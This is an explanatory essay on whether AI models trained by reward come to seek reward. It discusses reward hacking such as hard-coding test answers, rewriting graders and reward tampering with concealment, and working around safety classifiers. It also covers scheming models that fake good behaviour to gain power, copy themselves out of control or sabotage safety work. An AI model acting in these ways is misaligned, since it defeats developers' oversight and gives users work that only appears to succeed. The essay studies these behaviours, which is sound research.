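# Trained by reward or seeking reward: two explanations of AI misbehavior

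## What is the difference between being trained by reward and seeking reward?

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that an AI model's designers did not intend. For example, suppose a user asks a model to write a function and supplies unit tests, which are short programs that run the function on sample inputs and check the outputs. If the model fails to find a general solution, it may write code that recognizes the sample inputs and returns the expected answers. Every test then passes, but the function is useless for any other input. Anthropic, Claude's developer, described this behavior in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model did this occasionally, typically after several failed attempts at a real solution, and often left a comment in the code marking the special case.

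One explanation for why a model hard-codes answers is that doing so earned high scores during training, which made the model more likely to do it again. Another is that the model is trying to get a high score. The first explanation can be true while the second is false, though people often treat them as the same. Anthropic attributed the habit to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which explains how training produced it but leaves open what the model was trying to do, if anything.

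### How reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions in a given situation. This rule is stored in a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action can be a word, a command or a whole solution to a task. The policy draws an action according to these probabilities, and a grader gives the result a score, called the reward. The grader may be a set of unit tests, a human rater or a reward model, which is a separate network that predicts human ratings. An algorithm outside the model then adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more probable in similar situations, and the process repeats.

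In the standard setup, the reward is never an input to the model. The essay *Models Don't Get Reward* compares training to dog breeding. If you ask a hundred dogs to sit and breed from the ones that do, after enough generations the dogs will sit on command, even though none was ever given a biscuit. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the comparison is limited, because training adjusts one set of parameters in small steps rather than picking the best of many finished models. The result therefore depends partly on which policies lie along the way. If slightly clumsier versions of a policy score very badly, training is less likely to reach that policy, even if the finished version would score as well as any other.

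### A worked example

The arithmetic is small enough to do by hand. Suppose a policy has only two actions, hard-coding the answers and solving the task honestly, and only one parameter, a number d called a logit. The probability of hard-coding is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

so that a higher d means more hard-coding. Let d start at about −2.20, which gives p = 0.10. Hard-coding always passes the tests and earns a reward of 1. Honest solving passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average.

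After each attempt, a common training rule changes d by the learning rate (a step size that the developers choose) times the reward times a term for the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. That last term is 1 − p for hard-coding and −p for honest solving. A successful hard-coded attempt therefore pushes d up, and a successful honest one pushes it down. Weighting each push by how often it occurs gives the expected update:

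learning rate × [p × 1 × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.4 × p] = learning rate × p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.4)

Suppose the learning rate is 10, which is large enough for the effect to show within a few steps. The first update adds 10 × 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.54 to d, which raises p, the probability of cheating, from 0.10 to about 0.16. The second adds about 0.81 to d and raises p to about 0.30. The next two raise p to about 0.60 and then 0.86.

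The rewards, 1 and 0.4, appear in this calculation only as multipliers in the update. The policy consists of d, which doesn't represent the reward, the grader or the tests. If the developers switched to a grader that gave hard-coded answers zero, the policy would keep hard-coding 86% of the time until new updates lowered d. Calling this policy a reward seeker would add nothing to the description and would lead to a wrong prediction about its behavior on the day of the switch.

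The factor p(1 − p) also matters, because training can only strengthen an action that the policy sometimes takes. If p had started at 1 in 10,000, with the same rewards and learning rate, it would have needed roughly 1,700 updates to reach 0.10. So explaining a behavior by training requires showing both that the behavior would have scored well and that it, or something close enough to it, occurred during training.

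The same training rule can be applied to a different policy. Each task now comes with an accurate note about the grader. In some tasks, according to the note, only the test results count; in others, a reviewer reads the code and rejects hard-coded answers. The new policy has a logit that sets the probability q of doing whatever the note implies will score best. If following the note earns 1 and ignoring it earns 0.4 on average, the expected update is again the learning rate times q(1 − q) times 0.6, and q climbs from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.30.

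This model does track reward, since changing the note changes its behavior on the same task without further training. The same change has no effect on the original policy, whose choice does not depend on the note. Yet on tasks where only the test results count, training strengthens hard-coding in both policies, and a reader could not tell them apart from a list of their cheats on those tasks.

OpenAI has published a real example of this. Researchers asked a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained an apparently stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. The example comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which describes such transcripts as cherry-picked,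 so it is evidence that the behavior exists but not of how common it is. There is some evidence that training can strengthen the behavior. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tracked a model through reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities and found that it increasingly favored hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on.

### Two explanations, and the slide between them

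A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, whatever produces it inside the model. A *selection explanation* is the claim that a model has a disposition because training reward strengthened it. A *goal attribution* is the claim that the model acts as it does because it is pursuing something, such as reward, approval or a finished task.

The two accounts answer different questions, so one model can fit both. The note-following policy fits both because reward strengthened it and its behavior depends on what the grader rewards. The original hard-coding policy fits a selection explanation, but we can't attribute a goal about reward to it. A model could also fit only the goal attribution. If a user told it to get the highest score by any means, it might pursue the score even though training had never rewarded it for cheating.

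*The slide* is the step from either account to the other without separate evidence for the second, which may still be true. For example, someone learns that training rewarded a model for passing tests and concludes that the model wants reward. Or someone reads a transcript in which a model works hard to beat a test and concludes that its training must have rewarded cheating.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains both kinds of claim, about different behaviors. Some training environments in which the model operated a computer had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related reward hacking then appeared in environments held out from training. A developer is well placed to give a selection explanation like this one because it can inspect the training environments. Anthropic audited them and removed the faulty ones from later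 runs. The card also covers rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, and describes these acts as "aimed at completing the user's task" rather than at any independent goal. An audit of training environments could not establish this goal attribution. The evidence would have to come from the model's actions and reasoning in those cases, and from what it would have done if the user's task had required something else.

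*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the outside evaluator METR, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated on tests of programming and AI research, once by replacing the scoring program with one that always returned a perfect result. The main text describes AI systems that "try" to get impossibly high scores, which implies that they have a goal. A footnote explains more carefully that the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's tests. Its cheating there is therefore evidence that it learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and that the habit carried over.

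This is a reasonable inference, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* disputes that METR's results fully establish it. A model might cheat because sound training, with a grader that never rewarded cheating, taught it to be persistent, and that persistence led it to cheat when it couldn't reach an honest solution. Training on documents about reward hacking can also induce cheating on tasks, without any faulty reward. This limited objection seems right, because bad behavior in a test is weak evidence about which particular behavior training rewarded unless someone also examines the training.

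Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives evidence about what the training did, which transcripts of a finished model cannot provide alone. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open-weight models. The later model in each pair came from the earlier one through further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Across eight settings with a loophole, the later model exploited the loophole more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with the training mixes including coding problems. Part of the rise may reflect competence, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. In one pair, the extra training also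 included a different method, which learns from comparisons between answers and may have contributed to the rise.

In one setting studied by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model plays a customer-service agent instructed to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. They reason that a model that cares about its ratings will withhold the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones, and they count the difference as gaming. That reasoning is sound, but a withheld link doesn't show that a model cares about ratings. A model might also withhold the link because angry conversations in its training text rarely end with a request for feedback. The difference is therefore not evidence about the model's goals, although the study's wording could suggest that it is.

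### What "reward hacking" lumps together

The term "reward hacking" makes it easy to confuse being trained by reward with seeking reward, because people use the term for a fault in training, a kind of behavior and a motive. NIST, the United States standards agency, uses it for a training problem in which models converge on unintended solutions that earn high reward. METR follows common usage and applies it to any cheating on a task. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* goes further and describes recent models as purposefully taking bad actions "to get high reward". TurnTrout, the pen name of the researcher Alex Turner, traces part of the confusion to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, whose definition covered both finding an unintended solution and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Three narrower terms distinguish these meanings.

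Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define *specification gaming* as taking an action that the developers or users did not intend but that scores highly on some evaluation. One example is hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In another, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The definition does not depend on the model's training or goals, so an observer can identify specification gaming from the task, the action and the score.

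*Reward tampering* is interfering with the process that computes the reward, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Anthropic tested whether milder gaming could lead to it. A model trained on a series of gameable tasks tampered with its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and took steps to hide the tampering in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never attempted it in 100,000 trials. This suggests that training on the gameable tasks led to the tampering, but it doesn't show whether the model was seeking reward or had learned a habit of editing whatever prevented a passing result.

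The distinction between tampering and specification gaming depends on what the edited file or program does. A model that hard-codes answers does not change the grader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests themselves to match its code's output. If those tests set the reward during training, that would be tampering. In a customer's project there is no reward, so the same edit only spoils the customer's tests. By this standard, o3 interfered with a grader when it replaced METR's scoring program, but no reward was at stake.

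*Reward-seeking* is choosing actions because of what the model believes its grader rewards. Unlike specification gaming and reward tampering, the term describes why a model acts. Højmark and colleagues call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward or the oversight process and its beliefs about them guide its behavior. The CoastRunners boat does not meet this requirement, regardless of its score. Their definition is broader than usual because it includes seeking approval from evaluation graders and deployment monitors. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting, so a model may think about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary chat. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

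TurnTrout has long argued that reinforcement learning does not by itself make a model pursue reward. He uses a stricter test for what he calls a reward optimizer, which must reliably prefer reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. The agent need not represent reward explicitly. An agent with no concept of a grader could therefore meet TurnTrout's definition through its choices alone and still fall outside the definition of Højmark and colleagues. Under their definition, a model that gives the grader's wishes some weight, though less than the user's, would show a degree of reward-seeking, but it would fail TurnTrout's test.

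A model can also seek reward without gaming anything. If its grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker does honest work, writes general solutions and doesn't tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues stress that it then behaves identically to a model that pursues the developers' intentions, and that the two behave differently only when the model comes to believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

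## Does being shaped by reward give a model the goal of getting reward?

A reward-seeker and an honest worker can behave alike throughout training, but reasoning about the training itself might tell us which to expect. Reinforcement learning favors policies that earn reward, but Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it doesn't follow that the model will want reward. His critics have given good reasons to expect some reward-seeking anyway, and Turner has since given up one of his own arguments.

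### Turner's argument

Suppose you go out for pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, you think that the shop is nearby, that seeing your friends will be fun, and that the slice in front of you is yours. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and a learning process makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. None of those thoughts was about reward, so you become more inclined to go for pizza, but not necessarily to pursue reward itself.

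Turner also considers the case where you picked up the slice because you thought the pizza would activate your reward circuitry. Learning would then have strengthened that way of deciding too, and after enough meals you might care about reward for its own sake. But this route starts with someone who already makes some decisions because of reward.

In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general, and now writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction weakens the argument a little, because an update to a large network can change any parameter that would make the action more likely, including some that had little to do with the original choice. Training can therefore create new ways of deciding. A model that starts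 with no thoughts about reward is less likely to become reward-seeking, but it still could.

Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant, so he replaces it with "cognition-updater". In his example, a trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot learns to recognize trash and pick it up. Later it works out that the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to seize the button, since training never strengthened acting to get the button pressed. A robot that cares about clearing trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would teach the robot to press buttons instead of clearing trash. This last step assumes that the robot came to care about trash before it came to care about reward. Turner expects that order, but he says he holds his model of the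 process weakly.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will end with a policy that maximizes reward. Value iteration, one such algorithm, keeps a table of the value of each state of the world and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, an agent following the table would eventually go there. Turner answers that the theorems' conditions fail outside small problems. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents will not explore that thoroughly.

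Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without first learning to predict the environment. He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward. He also says he has not analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now usually apply it.

Even within those limits, Turner has to answer the argument that because training selects policies with high reward, it should produce policies that aim at reward. He replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that evolution produced organisms that aim at inclusive genetic fitness. Evolution selected organisms for this fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives, but they don't aim at it. In his simpler example, an agent gets reward only on reaching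 a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

### What evolution selected for and what organisms want

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes the same mistake about evolution. Feedback in evolution looks somewhat like goal-seeking in an organism, which tempts people to treat the two as one process and conclude that, since evolution favors fitness, organisms strive for it. Tooby and Cosmides argue instead that past selection built an organism's mechanisms, and these mechanisms produce its present behavior. That behavior still promotes fitness only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones. They accept that some of the mechanisms seek goals, but hold that each goal belongs to the mechanism and has to be discovered by studying it.

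Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a phrase by Tooby and Cosmides and uses taste as an example. Early humans who liked sugar and fat, which were scarce and valuable, left more descendants. People today have inherited that liking and eat ice cream even when the extra calories harm them. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would refuse a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky distinguishes the cause of a taste bud, a long history of ancestors, from its structure, a sensor connected to learning circuitry. Only the structure is present in the person. Likewise, a model's reward history shaped its parameters, but its behavior in a new situation depends on the parameters themselves.

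The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection *of*" and "selection *for*", which make the point more exact. He illustrates them with a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower toward the base. Balls of different sizes and colors start at the top, and only the smallest can reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, there is selection *of* green balls, because they reach the bottom, but selection *for* small size only, because size determines which balls get through.

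In reinforcement learning, the model's actions determine the reward, so a motive affects the reward only through the actions it produces. If two motives would produce the same actions on every training task, training selects for those actions without favoring either motive. The comparison with the toy is imperfect, because a motive helps cause an action, while a ball's color plays no part in its fall. But it still shows why we can't identify a model's motive from a high training score.

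Philosophers have disputed whether this kind of difference is real when two traits always occur together. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini claimed that when two traits are perfectly correlated, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, rejects this claim. He argues that if Fodor were right, biologists who run experiments to find out which trait selection favors would be wasting their time, so a premise must be wrong. The toy could be tested by dropping in a small red ball. A trained agent could be tested in a similar way, by putting it in a situation where the things that occurred together in training no longer do.

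### CoinRun: an agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. Training lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

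The reward was correct throughout, and the agent had no loophole to exploit. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but unlike in specification gaming, it received a low score.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023). Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it 55.50% of the time, just by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Some of them worked for a company promoting a remedy, so they had an interest in the standard agent doing badly. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the agent also typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

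Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. The training method also used a second network, the critic, which learns to predict future reward and guides updates to the policy. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates. So the critic, though trained to predict reward, had learned to respond to the end of the level, while the policy had learned to go right.

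It is less clear that the agent had a goal of moving right. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. The probability of the path on the first explanation is an average over possible reward functions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

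p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

A similar average over fixed rules gives p_device(τ). An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. In a grid world small enough for the calculation, a path toward the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a mostly random path had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal rests on watching its behavior. A habit of running right while dodging hazards would explain most of that behavior. There is stronger evidence that rewarding the agent for getting the coin did not make it pursue the coin.

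In other environments, a single goal describes the agent's behavior even less well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They also trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that this network heads for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

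In CoinRun, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These results suggest that what an agent learns depends heavily on which possible goals its training distinguishes. This is a difficulty for Turner, because if training regularly separates completing a task from earning reward, and reinforces the behavior that earns reward, a model may learn to track reward.

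### Why reward-seeking might arise anyway

A commenter on Turner's essay argued that because graders make mistakes, the intended behavior sometimes earns less reward than another course of action. A model that understands the world well and chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will therefore tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task. Training should then favor the reward-seeking model, even without unusual exploration, because ordinary grading errors are enough to make the scores differ.

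The arithmetic of the hard-coding example shows how the argument works. Suppose the grader is sound on 95% of tasks, and on these a model earns 1 whether it finishes the task as intended or does whatever the grader will score highest. On the other 5%, finishing the task earns 0 and tracking the grader still earns 1. The averages are 0.95 and 1. If q is the probability of tracking the grader, the expected update is

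learning rate × q(1 − q) × 0.05

At the earlier learning rate of 10, q takes about 27 updates to rise from 0.10 to 0.50, compared with three when the difference in reward was 0.6. A long training run could therefore turn a small advantage into a strong disposition.

The advantage disappears, though, if the grader is perfect, or if tracking the grader reduces the model's reward by 5%, perhaps because the extra reasoning leads to errors. A model could also earn the same extra reward by learning a separate habit for each of the grader's faults. Tracking the grader earns more than these habits only when the faults vary enough that habits learned from some of them do not cover the rest.

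Turner replied to the commenter that an agent learning to leave a maze must distinguish exits from walls, so the training updates will build features that do so. He sees no similar pressure to represent the place in a computer where the reward is stored. This argument is persuasive for a maze, where the exit predicts the reward perfectly, but less so for a programming task in which correct code sometimes fails a faulty test, because a model that predicts what the test will accept gets more reward there.

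Another critic objected to the restriction to model-free methods, using an example with two levers. A simple network with no input is trained by policy gradient until it always chooses the left lever, which gives more reward. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left, much as the hard-coding policy kept hard-coding after the grader changed. A second network has a memory and receives the history of its rewards, and the levers' rewards sometimes switch during its training. After a swap, it will choose the wrong lever a few times and then change to the better one, with no change to its parameters. The training algorithm has no model of the environment, but the network it produced uses reward to work out what to do.

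So the kind of training algorithm does not determine how the trained policy makes its choices. The lever example depends on giving the network its past rewards as an input, which the standard setup does not do. But a coding model that runs unit tests sees the results, and if those tests also set the reward, it is in a similar position. The lever example does not show what such a network would do if earning reward and doing the task required different actions, because the network's only task is to earn reward.

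The same critic and Turner disagreed about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. The critic argued that with enough search, AlphaZero converges on the true outcome of the game, which is the reward, and gives up crude aims such as capturing pieces. Turner replied that the search relies on a network's learned estimates of how good each position is, so the program might be optimizing something that merely correlated with reward in the past. He agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from explicit search over reward. The dispute is hard to settle with board games because winning and reward coincide there.

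Others start from the theory of ideal agents. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) notes that this theory defines an ideal reinforcement learning agent as one that maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. This definition easily leads to the view that reinforcement learning by its nature produces reward maximizers, a view that Turner attributes to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans to maximize reward would probably intervene in the process that provides it. Their argument would be a serious warning if a developer built such an agent, but a definition of an ideal agent cannot show that a particular training run produced one.

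The philosopher De Font-Reaulx argues that people and animals can learn from a signal without trying to obtain it. For example, light on the retina updates your estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree. He proposes that reward signals are similarly evidence about a deeper quantity that the mind tries to increase. An agent like this would have no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, because that would only give it misleading evidence. His theory is about natural minds and doesn't establish what language models do, but it does show that an agent can learn from reward, and act rationally, without aiming at reward.

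The CoinRun agent learned from the pixels of a video game and had no concept of a grader, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, reward functions and cheating AI systems before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore start with the kind of thought that Turner's route to reward-seeking requires. Evolution is a poor guide to language models in this respect, because it shaped human desires long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness. Højmark and colleagues, who tried to measure reward-seeking directly in 2026 experiments, call it a natural attractor as training scales up, because tracking the grader is a reliable strategy under almost any reward function.

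### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

Turner accepts the point about language models in a follow-up. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to form early in training to become a system's main goal, before the system knew what reward was. He no longer endorses this argument. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely, partly because a model may learn from its training text that smart AIs pursue reward and then act out that stereotype. Language models have also proved easier to steer than he expected, and he thinks a developer could easily get one to prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

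He still denies that reward is by definition a trained system's goal, and he still holds that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. These claims would stand even if someone found a model that cared only about reward. He also still predicts that reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that primarily optimizes its reward signal, though evidence could overturn this prediction. In his view, models that hard-code test answers do not refute it, because the 2022 essay was not about specification gaming. He also doesn't think a model refutes it by mentioning reward in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting. The model might be using the word loosely to mean doing well, echoing text about AI, seeking reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for itself.

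To support the prediction, Turner cites the reward-tampering experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). He says the model tampered with its reward in eight of about 33,000 trials, but the published count is 45. He may have misremembered the seven trials in which the model also tried to hide its tampering. The correct rate is still only about 0.14%.

Denison and colleagues had trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to its reward function. If this training had made reward the model's overriding goal, we would expect it to have tampered far more often. The result counts against a dominant and reckless desire for reward, but much less against a weaker one, or against a model that seeks reward but does not notice the opportunity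 or thinks tampering too risky.

Turner has also said that his prediction would be wrong if researchers published a result showing that a system trained by reinforcement learning meets his standard for a reward optimizer, choosing reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks. The behavior must come from standard training, so a model that developers told to maximize reward, or trained on examples of doing so, would not count. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

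This is a useful test of a strong claim because it makes the model choose between its task and reward, which normally go together. But the last condition makes the test narrower than Turner's own concept of reward optimization. He writes in the follow-up that the concept includes choosing actions because they maximize reward, without any tampering, and that nobody yet knows how to test for this reliably. A model could abandon its tasks for reward nine times out of ten and still fail to meet the test's conditions if it didn't tamper with the reward process.

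The argument that a model selected by reward must have reward as its goal therefore fails. Evolution and CoinRun are counterexamples to the general rule it relies on, and neither depends on the parts of Turner's essay that he has withdrawn. But these counterexamples are not evidence that a given language model lacks the goal. Such a model may have started with the concept of reward and then been trained with faulty graders that rewarded it for using the concept. Determining whether it seeks reward requires evidence about that model beyond the fact that reward shaped it.

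## What motives could the same reward have produced, and what would each do elsewhere?

Training can strengthen a habit of hard-coding test answers just as much as a desire for reward, but the two lead to different behavior once the grader changes. So before looking for evidence that a model seeks reward, it helps to list the other motives its training could have produced and work out how the model would behave in a new situation under each one.

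### From an action in training to influence in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a method for making such a list. Their main idea is that a motive tends to gain influence over a model if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. They illustrate this with a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the chain of causes is

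action → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

A high reward gives whatever in the network produced the action more influence on what the model does once people are using it. That influence could bring long-term power, which would help with almost any goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside the model that affects its actions. One way to measure a pattern's influence is to disable it and see how far the probabilities of the model's actions move. Suppose a model hard-codes 86% of the time, and disabling one part of its network brings this down to 10%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is then

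0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.86) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.14) ≈ 1.46

If disabling the part changed nothing, the result would be 0.

A motivation, in this sense, is a pattern that favors actions the model expects to lead to some outcome. This is weaker than the everyday notion. A motivation could be as minor as a preference for closing every bracket opened in code, and having one doesn't imply that the network has separate components for goals and beliefs.

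To see whether training would strengthen a motive, we can ask whether pursuing the outcome it aims for also increases the motive's influence in deployment, even if the outcome itself doesn't cause the increase. Suppose a model wants a high reward number to appear in the training log. If it can do this only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. If it can edit the log without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, it may do that instead, and then training won't strengthen the motive. Whether training strengthens a motive can therefore depend on what the model is able to do.

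### Fitness-seekers, schemers and proxy mixes

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum reward in this setup. One is that of a *fitness-seeker*, which aims for influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. The reward-seeker is the most familiar example of a fitness-seeker.

A *schemer* has a goal it could achieve by gaining influence in deployment. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to score well now, so that developers deploy it and it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith defines the term more narrowly, as a model that aims at reward in training specifically to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He put the chance of getting one at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train a model that was coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and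 somewhat better than human level.

A *proxy mix* is a set of narrower aims and habits that together score well. The coding agent might want correct tests to pass, want faulty tests to pass too, and like writing the kind of comments that the reward model scores highly. In the right balance, these motives would produce the same actions in training as a desire for reward. Some may be active only in certain settings. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an experimental Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking in programming tasks but behaved well in chat.

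If two motives always lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same average reward. In the update rule used earlier for hard-coding, the change depends on the difference between two average rewards, which here is zero. More training of the same kind will therefore make the model better at its tasks without, on average, shifting the balance between the motives.

Different motives will rarely earn exactly the same reward. A schemer might give up some reward to copy itself out of the developers' control, or to do deliberately poor work on safety research. It might also misbehave in a trap that it mistakes for a real opportunity, and the developers would then train the behavior away. The motives that developers intend lose reward whenever the grader makes mistakes. But training usually stops well short of the highest possible reward, so a motive that scores slightly worse than another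 can still end up controlling the model's behavior.

Carlsmith instead divides models first by whether they are *training-gaming*, meaning that they understand how their training works and aim at reward. Some would do this because they value reward for its own sake. Schemers would do it to gain power, and goal-guarding schemers in particular would do it to stop training from changing their goals. Other models don't aim at reward. Carlsmith imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins. A "training saint" values the coins themselves, and a "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" values something closely correlated with them in training. If the CoinRun agent had a goal at all, it belongs in this last group. A coding model that cheats only because it wants tests to pass also belongs there, so it isn't training-gaming in Carlsmith's sense.

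### Varieties of fitness-seeker

Reward is only one thing a fitness-seeker might want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's January 2026 follow-up, describes three main varieties.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* aims to get the reward for the current episode. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, and it may be shorter than a conversation. If developers reward a model for its code and then, separately, for confessing to any cheating, the code and the confession are different episodes. A reward-on-the-episode seeker could therefore hard-code the answers, then admit it, and collect full reward both times.

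A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the action it is taking now. Many algorithms strengthen each action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of a task. If they don't discount it, every action in the task has the same return, and this kind of model behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The two can differ when developers score individual steps by different standards. Mallen thinks a model that cares only about its current action might be less likely to seize power, since no single action would be enough.

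A *deployment-influence seeker* wants its present dispositions to keep shaping the model's behavior after release, even if it gets less reward now. It differs from a reward-seeker in an *honest test*, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even though it knows the developers will probably train the tendency away. An influence-seeker refuses so that it won't be caught, and a schemer would probably refuse for the same reason, so a refusal is weak evidence of good motives. The test also works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train a model not to fail honest tests, it may just learn to distrust such offers.

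A model's influence in deployment depends on more than reward, because developers also test models and decide which ones to release. If they keep rejecting models that visibly seek reward, they may get a model with the motives they intended, but they may also get an influence-seeker or a schemer, either of which has a reason to pass inspection.

Mallen also lists less obvious possibilities. Some algorithms score several attempts at the same task against one another. This could produce a model that wants to get more reward than the other attempts and would sabotage them if it could. Another model might want above all to keep the developers from noticing anything they would want to fix.

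### One cheat, five motives

Suppose a coding model hard-codes answers in training whenever it can't find a general solution. The tests are always visible, the reward depends on their results, and hard-coding earns full reward. At least five motives would explain this behavior. The model might have a habit triggered by visible tests. It might also want the tests to pass, want to look successful to whoever checks its work, want the reward itself, or want the developers to keep and deploy it.

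The model could now face five new situations. In the first, the user describes a function but supplies no tests. In the second, the user supplies tests with a note that the results don't count toward any score. In the third, the model can claim full reward immediately and leave the tests failing, but the developers will see that it did. In the fourth, there are tests, but there is no grader and nobody will look at the results. In the fifth, the grader now gives full marks only to code that fails the tests. In all five, the model believes what it is told and still can't find a general solution.

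The table below is a derivation from the definitions of the motives and contains no experimental data.

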